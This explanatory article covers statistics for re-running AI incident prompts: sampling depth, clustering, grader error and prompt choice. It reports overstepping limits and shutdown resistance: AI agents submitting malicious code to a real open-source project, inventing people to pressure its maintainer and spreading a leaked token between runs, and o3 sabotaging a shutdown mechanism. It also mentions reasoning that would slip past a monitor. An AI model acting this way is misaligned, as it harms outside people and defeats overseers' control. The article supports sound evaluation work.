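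When both versions answer the same set of prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for every model, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt removes that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Pairing gives no such reduction for re-runs of a single incident prompt.

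### What repeated sampling of prompts has found

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) is Broadwater's name for sampling the same prompts many times to find failures that a quick test would miss. The name comes from electronics stress tests, which use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. The main study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, with five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

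In the quick test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. But in the deep test at temperature zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%, on the broadest definition of failure. The estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes an earlier version that used the same four models and about 225 prompts. Three samples produced no failure in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. In one of the paper's graphs, the estimated failure rate rises from near zero as samples accumulate.

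That conclusion can't be right for the failure rate. The average of k/n is p at every n, so a smaller sample makes the estimate noisier without lowering it on average. Sampling depth also can't explain the gap between Gemma's two results. The study's scoring key gives half marks for failing to refuse and none for harmful text or gibberish. Scored that way, Gemma's deep-test answers would average about 0.88. The quick test had 270 answers, so chance is very unlikely to have raised the average to 0.978. Something else about the two tests, perhaps the grading, must have differed.

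A follow-up study settles the question. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran Qwen and Gemma on 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts, first with 5 samples per prompt and then, separately, with 150:

| Model | Samples per prompt | Failure rate | Prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | 7.50% | 771 |
| Qwen | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 |
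| Gemma | 5 | 0.63% | 84 |
| Gemma | 150 | 0.63% | 290 |

Taking thirty times as many samples per prompt barely changed the overall failure rates, but it doubled the number of Qwen prompts known to cause failures and more than tripled the number for Gemma. The binomial formula predicts this, since a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of failing at least once in 5 samples and a 78% chance in 150. Testing with few samples per prompt therefore underestimates how many prompts can cause a failure, but not how often the model fails overall.

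Miller's formula for the variance of an average over prompts leads to the same advice. The variance is (V + W/K)/N, where N is the number of prompts, K the number of samples of each, V the variation between prompts and W the average variation within a prompt. More samples per prompt reduce only W/K, so beyond a few samples it is better to add prompts. But when an investigator has a single incident prompt, all the uncertainty comes from W, and only more re-runs can reduce it. The 20 to 50 samples at which APST's averages settled are too few for that purpose, because even 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 6%.

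Broadwater and Broadwater also tested a way to choose which prompts to re-run on a limited budget. They trained a simple classifier on the 5-sample results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. This method helps find dangerous prompts, but the failure rate among the prompts it selects does not estimate the rate for the whole set.

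An interval can be narrow and still be far from the failure rate that a similar study finds. Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs in the main APST study and 0.63% in the follow-up, although both studies used AIR-BENCH prompts and counted Gemma's failures in much the same way. They differed in their choice of prompts and in their settings. Each had thousands of outputs, so the formulas above would give each a narrow interval, nowhere near the other study's result.

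Recommendations for very small samples usually address an easier question than how often a model fails. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled a Llama model's answers to each prompt 20 times and measured how often a smaller sample gave the same majority verdict. One answer matched 92.5% of the time and three answers 95%, and Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt. But a majority verdict shows only whether the model fails more than half the time, so a prompt that produces bomb-making instructions in 2 of 20 runs would count as safe.

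### Matching the number of runs to the claim

Showing that an incident can happen again takes only one failure among the re-runs. The second column of the planning table gives the number of runs that will probably catch one, which is 29 for a 10% failure rate and 299 for a 1% rate. If none of the runs fails, the investigator can report an upper limit on the failure rate but can't conclude that the incident was unrepeatable. The lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* when they applied Clopper–Pearson intervals to a single prompt. They saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7, so they had no useful lower limit, but they saw four at 1.0.

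A claim that a failure is common needs a threshold, such as one run in ten, and the lower limit of the confidence interval must be above it. A few dozen runs are often enough. If a model fails in 10 of 30 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 19% to 51%. That is too wide for a precise estimate, but it supports the claim that the model fails more than one time in ten on that prompt.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below X takes about 3/X runs if none fail, 4.7/X if one fails, and 6.3/X if two fail. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is roughly 30,000, 47,000 or 63,000 runs. Even if the real rate is only 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. Investigators should therefore decide before they start how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. If they keep adding runs until the result supports the claim, the 95% confidence level no longer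 holds.

To show that version B is safer than version A, a developer needs an interval for the difference in failure rates that excludes zero. For rare failures, this needs the most runs of the four claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B fails half as often as A, each version needs about 80 runs if A's failure rate is 40%, 430 if it is 10%, 4,670 if it is 1% (a figure Kaur also gives), and 47,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. A developer that tries to fix a 1-in-1,000 failure and then reports 1,000 runs without a failure hasn't shown that the fix worked, because the old version would have had a 37% chance of passing the same test.

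## What can make a correctly calculated interval misleading?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If runs affect one another, if the grader makes mistakes, or if the investigator decides what to count after seeing the results, extra runs can do harm by narrowing the interval around the wrong failure rate.

### Runs that affect each other

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for capture-the-flag exercises. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's August *Incident Report*, staff found after a security alert on July 28 that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. The project was on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had also invented people to press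 the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a blog post by the company Chaos Labs, reports that the agent found the project by searching GitHub for names from the fictional scenario.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. For 9 failed runs out of 43, the Wilson interval is 11% to 35%.

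That interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to Chaos Labs, the link between runs was a GitHub access token that a Mythos 5 agent had posted publicly. Agents in other runs used it to take over the same account and turned a shared repository into a message board. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also found the token, so even Sol's single failing run depended partly on what Mythos 5 had done.

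Suppose, for illustration, that four of the nine Mythos 5 runs failed only because the agents came across these leftovers. Without the leftovers, 5 runs in 43 would have failed, and the interval would be 5% to 24%. So when failures spread between runs, both the rate and the interval are wrong, and no formula can recover the rate for isolated runs from the total. Investigators have to trace which runs affected which, or remove everything the agents left and repeat the runs.

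The isolated rate isn't always the one that matters. A company that runs hundreds of agents on a shared network might want to know how often the whole group goes wrong. For that question, the unit is the group, and AISI's test was closer to one run than to 43. Kaur similarly points out that in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke failures, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

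The runs also differed systematically. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so the error can't fully explain the misbehavior, but the overall 21% is an average over two situations whose underlying rates of misbehavior may be very different.

AISI did not estimate a likelihood from its counts. It explained that it had observed a few events under very specific conditions and could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts or outside testing. It claimed only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which is about as much as these runs can support.

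### Many samples from a few prompts

Runs can be dependent without any contact between them, because they share a prompt. If a prompt fails in 40% of its first 25 runs, the next 25 will probably look much the same, and they add little to what an investigator knows about other prompts. Survey statisticians met this problem long ago with people from the same household. Their correction is the design effect:

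design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same propensity to fail and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

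Suppose an investigation samples 20 prompts 50 times each, and the correlation between samples of the same prompt is ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 64 independent runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that the interval widens by the square root of the design effect, which is almost a factor of four here. If 10% of the runs fail, the 95% margin is ±1.9 percentage points when the runs are treated as independent, and ±7.4 points after correction.

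Taking more samples of the same 20 prompts barely helps, because the effective number of runs can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however large m gets. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 prompts, with five samples each, would raise the effective number to about 455.

A correlation near 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258. At that correlation, the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent answers.

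The correction applies if the claim is about a wider class of inputs that the 20 prompts represent, because prompts differ and another 20 would have given another average. It doesn't apply if the claim concerns only those 20 prompts or a single incident prompt. An investigator who needs the correction can calculate one failure rate per prompt and treat the 20 rates as the data, as Miller also recommends. Twenty prompts may still be too few. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups (here, prompts), below which the standard corrections tend to leave the margin of error too small.

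Clustering is most misleading when no failures are observed. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 prompts and a within-prompt correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 5 under a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure rises from 0.3% to about 1.9%.

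Putting the effective number, 64, into the rule of three would also have given a wrong answer, 4.7%. Kaur warns against that shortcut because the design effect describes only the variance. She recommends reporting the ordinary exact interval alongside one that models the clustering. The value of ρ has to come from another test, because a test without failures can't show how failures cluster.

AISI's own follow-up shows that a finding can hold up despite these problems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of 500 runs, five per scenario. The naive interval is 56% to 64%. In the extreme case, if all five runs of a scenario always agreed, there would effectively be only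 100 results, and the interval would be 50% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 32%, with an interval of 24% to 42% under the same assumption, so Mythos 5 still did clearly worse. However, one automated pipeline wrote all 100 scenarios, so they may resemble one another, and none of these intervals allows for that.

### Errors by the grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Consider a model that fails once in 1,000 runs, and a grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 runs, the expected counts are:

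| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.1% of the outputs, with a 95% interval of 1.03% to 1.16%, but fewer than a tenth of the flagged outputs are real failures. The true failure rate is eleven times lower than the flagged share, even though the narrow interval makes the estimate look precise.

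Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Call the true rate p, the flagged share a, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and harmless outputs that it gets wrong, so

a = s × p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.01094 − 0.01)/0.94, or 0.1%, which is right.

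Investigators have to estimate s and c from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled. For rare failures, the corrected rate is extremely sensitive to the estimate of the specificity, c. If the calibration set put the specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected failure rate would double to 0.2%, and at 98.9% it would fall below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate falls below zero whenever the flagged share is lower than the grader's false-positive rate. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless outputs labelled by people, at which point it would make as much sense for people to grade the test directly.

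Correcting a measured failure rate for the grader's errors works well when failures are common, but it can give impossible results when they are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. Against 164 human-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. If a grader that accurate flagged 60% of runs in a safety test, the corrected rate would be 68%. If it flagged 1%, the corrected rate would be negative.

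The corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the calibration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for this interval and a method for choosing which outputs people should label to make it as narrow as possible. The study of reviewers used a bootstrap, which recalculated the result 10,000 times on resampled data. Each time, it drew whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity. The interval was the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole prompts the same way would account for both clustering and grader error.

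A weak grader is harder to correct for, because the correction divides by s + c − 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as this number gets small. One alternative in that paper avoids the division. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled outputs and adjusts it by some fraction of the difference between the grader's flag rates on the whole test and on the labelled part. But if the model fails once in 1,000 runs, a labelled sample of a few hundred will probably contain no failures, so the adjustment would start from a rate of zero.

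A grader's low sensitivity is easy to overlook because it makes the measured failure rate reassuringly low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined model graders for agents that handle customer transactions and found that the grader recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A measured rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence about the true rate.

Grading the same output again with the same grader doesn't help much, since the grader tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model provided as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on the main benchmark.

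For rare failures, the best remedy is usually to have people read every flagged output. In the example, they would read 1,094 outputs and find 95 of the 100 failures. Finding the other five is much harder. If people read 1,000 of the outputs that the grader passed and found no failures, up to 0.3% of the passed outputs could still be failures, which is three times the rate under investigation. Testing the grader on known failures, such as the incident itself and variations of it, takes less work, but these may be easier to recognise than the failures it misses.

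All of these methods assume that the grader is equally accurate on everything it grades, which is particularly doubtful in an incident investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. A grader with the same weakness would have lower sensitivity for models that justify their failures in their reasoning, and so would underestimate how often those models fail. In AISI's follow-up, Opus 5 graded every output, including its own. A separate calibration set for each model, labelled by people who don't know which model wrote each output, would show whether the grader's accuracy differs between models.

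### Choices made after seeing the results

A failure rate also depends on choices that an investigator can make after seeing how each would change the result. Järviniemi and colleagues used scenarios with several stages, and in the same 200 runs Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27%, delivered malicious code in 8% and influenced a human reviewer in 6%. An investigator could report any of these as the failure rate. In 153 of those runs, the model also ran out of room in its context window (the text it can process at once) before it had used all its turns. Järviniemi and colleagues kept these unfinished runs and warned that the true rates could be higher. Excluding them would have left 47 runs and different percentages.

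The wording of a question can also matter. Investigators studied the incident itself by going back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced the earlier transcript with a summary, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let each model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (Wilson interval 4% to 30%).

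They then asked the models about the situation separately. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all of them Claude models, showed a clear gap between answer and action. The paper reports both results, but an investigator who published only one could honestly report either a problem across the industry or a problem with three Claude models.

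Another of their measures may be biased in a subtler way. They found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated than any other model did. They compiled a list of 15 invalid reasons by reading the models' answers, then counted how often each one appeared. If most of the answers they read while making the list were Mythos 5's, the list would cover its invalid reasons more completely than those of other models. Drawing equally on every model to make the list would remove that bias, but making it from one half of the answers and counting in the other half would not.

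Stopping as soon as the result suits the investigator raises the chance of a false finding by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose two versions of a model fail equally often, and an investigator compares them after each of ten equal batches of runs, planning to stop as soon as the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single comparison. Investigators can still check along the way if they plan for it. With ten checks, using an interval of about 99% each time brings the overall risk back to 5%.

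Reporting only some prompts can mislead in much the same way. If ten variations of an incident prompt each have a true failure rate of exactly 10%, and each is run 30 times, there is a 23% chance that at least one variation fails 7 times or more. The interval for 7 failures in 30 runs is 12% to 41%, so that variation, published alone, would seem to be worse than 10% even though the calculation contained no mistake. Fresh runs of the same variation would usually show a lower rate.

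The original incident does not belong in the count because it prompted the investigation, so it was certain to be a failure. If 100 re-runs produce no failures, the result is 0 in 100. Adding the incident to make it 1 in 101 would raise the interval's lower limit above zero without any new evidence.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

The usual safeguard is to make such choices before the results exist and leave a record that others can check. Kaur proposes that AI developers publish the categories of harm, the rates they intend to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. After an incident, the definition of failure can't be entirely independent of events, since everyone knows what the model did, but investigators can still settle the definition before the first re-run that counts toward the estimate.

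For an incident like AISI's, a protocol might specify 300 runs on a stated prompt, with a new GitHub account and a wiped machine for each. It would define failure as any attempt to send code or messages to a person outside the exercise, with examples of borderline cases. Two people would read every flagged run without knowing which model produced it. The protocol would also state in advance that a run with a misconfigured prompt stays in the record, but a new run replaces it in the count. Without that rule, someone who wanted a low rate could exclude failing runs afterward by calling them defective.

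None of this prevents exploration, which an investigation needs. Nobody could have planned for a leaked access token before reading the transcripts. Investigators can try whatever they like in a pilot, write the protocol once they know what they want to test, and then count only new runs. If the grader fails partway through and they have to change the plan, they can report both the planned and the revised analysis. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the incident because it so often recognised the simulation. They gave the reason and put the model's results in an appendix.

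A protocol fixed in advance can also be a bad one, with a vague definition or an unrepresentative set of prompts. And a developer can run the test privately, see the result, and only then register a plan to run it. This is tempting because re-runs take little effort, and nobody could detect it from the date on the plan. Someone other than the developer could detect it by inspecting a complete log of every run on the incident prompt since the day of the incident.

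## Which prompts should the rate be measured over?

Every failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, even if the set has only one member. It has no definite meaning until the investigator states which inputs belong to the set and how much each one counts. Together, those two choices make up the prompt neighborhood. If the model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, and that prompt has weight wᵢ, the rate over k prompts is

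R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "missed my pill last nite, take 2 now?" The chatbot says yes, and the patient falls ill. Investigators re-run that exact message many times, and the model gives the same bad advice in 40% of runs.

They then write 19 other versions of the question. The model fails 20% of the time on three of them and 1.25% on the other sixteen. With equal weights, the rate over all 20 wordings is (40 + 3 × 20 + 16 × 1.25)/20, or 6%. They then look at everything patients send to the chatbot. One message in 30 asks about a missed dose, patients use the 20 wordings equally often, and the model never gives this advice in reply to anything else. The rate over all messages is therefore 6%/30, or 0.2%.

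So the same model fails 40%, 6% or 0.2% of the time, depending on the prompts. The weight given to each prompt matters as much as the list of prompts. If half of the patients who ask about a missed dose use the incident wording, the rate over the same 20 wordings rises from 6% to 22%. By choosing the weights, someone could get any figure between 1.25% and 40% from the same prompts and runs.

### Five neighborhoods, from narrow to wide

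The right neighborhood depends on what the investigators want to know:

| Prompts | Weights | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The exact incident input | All on one prompt | Was the outcome a fluke, given what the model received? |
| Rewordings with the same meaning | Usually equal | Did the failure depend on the exact words? |
| Versions with one fact changed | None, since each version gets its own rate | What in the input brought the failure about? |
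| Similar requests from other users | Equal for each request received | How likely was the failure for other people who asked for much the same thing? |
| A sample of all real traffic | Equal for each request received | How often does the failure happen in use? |

For an agent, the exact input includes its standing instructions and every tool result up to the moment of failure. This input can be many thousands of words long, so rewording the user's one-line request changes very little of it. The edited replays of the Claude incidents mostly belong in the third row, because the researchers changed one piece of evidence or one instruction and kept the rest of the transcript the same.

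The fourth neighborhood needs a written rule for what counts as similar. "Any message about a missed dose" gives 6% in the pharmacy example, while "any message about medicines" would give a much lower figure because it would include many harmless questions. Developers also build tests from their own incidents. After a long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused that use, turned the observed failures into adversarial tests, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests like these can show whether a fix works, but their failure rates don't estimate how often users meet the problem, because the company chose cases that had already gone wrong.

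### How much wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies only separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures how much a model's score changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of later work, describes a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. It also cites a 45-percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts for one Llama model. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

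Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the variation to rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates.

That's reassuring about benchmark scores but less so about rare failures. A harmful answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand would barely affect an accuracy score. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. A language model did the grading here too, but the probabilities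 still often differed by several orders of magnitude between versions of the same request. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst rewrite.

These examples show the highest of 25 estimates, so a typical rewrite would change the estimate less. Some rewrites also changed the request slightly, for example by replacing "make someone feel inferior" with "belittle". But when the researchers sampled the worst rewrites directly, harmful answers appeared sooner, so the differences aren't just noise in the estimates. The tested models were fairly small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to rewording.

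An investigator who wants a failure rate over rewordings needs many rewordings, with a few runs of each, because runs of the same prompt are correlated. Who writes them also matters. Grok-3's rewordings include "What strategies can I employ", which is not how most people type. If a model fails mainly on hurried or misspelled messages, polished paraphrases will miss the problem.

### Changing one fact at a time

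To find out what caused a failure, investigators can change one fact in the prompt and see whether the failure rate changes. But changing a fact also changes the wording, which may affect the rate on its own. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer to 14.9% of them, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, so the 14.9% on its own is weak evidence of gender bias.

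Their remedy is to compare each factual edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied it to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still detect real effects. They found clear gender bias with it when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

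Incident investigators have another reason to use such a control. They picked the incident prompt because the model failed on it, so its failure rate is probably higher than that of similar prompts, and almost any edit will tend to lower it. Suppose the pharmacy investigators delete "last nite" and the rate falls from 40% to 4%. The other 19 wordings also fail about 4% of the time on average, so an ordinary rewording would have lowered the rate just as much. The drop therefore doesn't show that the phrase itself caused the failures, for example by making the timing vague. To blame a particular fact, the investigators would need to show that changing it lowers the rate more than several neutral edits of the same size do.

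### The dispute over resisting shutdown

A well-known disagreement about AI behaviour was largely about how the instructions were worded. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when it had been told in advance to allow the shutdown. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility of a "survival drive".

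The interpretability team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
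| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance mention, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The models' written reasoning supports the team's explanation. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had received the advance warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

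The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, including submitting answers early or reading the shutdown script, so the other 93% of runs weren't all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates aren't directly comparable. The rise from 84% to 100% also reflects two changes to the instructions. The new version stated the priority and told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some earlier runs counted as non-compliant, Gemini had taken no action, believing that this was how to comply.

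Palisade had meanwhile tried further variations, listed in its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The instructions became successively firmer, from "please allow yourself to be shut down" to a version in capitals that was to take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't end it. But Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording, according to Live Science.

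The DeepMind team then ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well there too. So at least part of the disagreement came from the prompts rather than the test environments. Both groups had told the models that shutdown took priority, but DeepMind's prompt also included a sentence about continuing to request problems. That sentence may explain the difference, and running both prompts with and without it would test this.

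The team concluded that behaviour this sensitive to instructions is poor evidence of a drive to survive. It didn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure put Gemini's failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that prompt in that environment. A commenter on the post objected that a clear instruction might override a model's reasoning about avoiding shutdown without removing it. That's a fair point about what the models might do in other situations, but it doesn't make the original test good evidence of a survival drive, because models that were simply confused would produce the same results.

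Neither group measured the rate over a stated set of instructions that developers might plausibly write. If an agent resisted shutdown in a real incident, investigators would want that rate as well as the rate for the original instruction. The rate for the original instruction would show how likely the event was, and DeepMind's wording would suggest a remedy, but only the rate over the wider set would show how often other developers should expect the same problem.

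### Certificates over a declared set of prompts

One way to make the choice of prompts less arbitrary is to write it down so exactly that a computer can draw prompts from it. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, do this for social bias. Their certificate puts bounds on a probability that depends on a distribution of prompts Δ, a bias detector D and a language model L:

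C(Δ, D, L) = Pr[D finds no bias in L's answers to a random draw from Δ]

Each draw is a group of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention, such as "man" or "woman". Every prompt in the group starts with the same random prefix, which may be a string of random tokens or a mixture of jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The program draws many groups independently, the detector checks the answers to each, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into an interval. Because every trial uses a fresh draw, the interval applies to the whole distribution without a correction for clustering.

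Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, later created a small programming language for defining these distributions. An investigator could use something like it to write a program that randomly picks a drug, a patient age and a way of asking about a missed dose, each with stated weights. A rival expert could then re-run the program, or change one weight and see how the failure rate changes.

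Their own results show how much the rate depends on the distribution of prompts. They gave Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, 200 simulated driving scenes per condition and asked whether a right turn was possible. The 95% interval for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Both certificates are valid, but neither gives the rate for a real city. If a tenth of the scenes had heavy rain and the rest were clear, the model would be right about 75% of the time, compared with about 45% if half had heavy rain.

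The road was always clear in this test, so the model's error in rain was to say that it couldn't turn when it could. The researchers still call this result a critical safety risk. On a question about whether to stop, the same model did better in rain than in clear weather. A failure rate can therefore have a valid interval even if the failure being measured isn't the one that matters.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) extends certification to distributions of whole conversations, including some in which the next question depends on whether the model has just refused. *BEAVER* (2025) samples only the prompts. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed bounds by working through the model's possible outputs.

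A sampling-based certificate is an ordinary confidence interval for the failure rate over a precisely defined neighborhood of prompts, not a guarantee of safety. The method does not ensure that the neighborhood is realistic. Its main advantage for an investigation is that it makes the choice of neighborhood explicit, so people can dispute it.

### Prompts taken from real conversations

The obvious way to weight prompts realistically is to sample them from real use. For their forecasts at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues drew messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, so common kinds of request counted more than rare ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users.

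The team did not sample conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, from ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or from developers using the API. It also excluded any conversation with an attached file, so sampling more conversations would not have revealed a failure that occurred only when people uploaded contracts.

Within those limits, the choice of prompts caused little error. To isolate its effect, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer both conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and newer ones from its own deployment. Using the older conversations would have put the estimates off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences in the software around the model caused the larger errors, including the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

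OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real messages that had previously made models misbehave. For misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half between models, these prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, which is close to chance. Prompts from ordinary traffic predicted it in 12 of the 13. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as using ordinary traffic, because many of the rates had hardly changed. An investigator with a recent deployment rate for the previous model should at least compare any new estimate with it.

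Models are also less likely to recognise real conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model could also recognise carefully written variations of an incident prompt as tests, so it's worth checking whether it takes them for real requests.

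Outside investigators usually can't see private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models failed more often 64% of the time. They are accurate enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one, but not to compare two similar models. Because WildChat consists of chats, it is also of little use for estimating how often agents fail when they edit files or run commands.

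### Average or worst case

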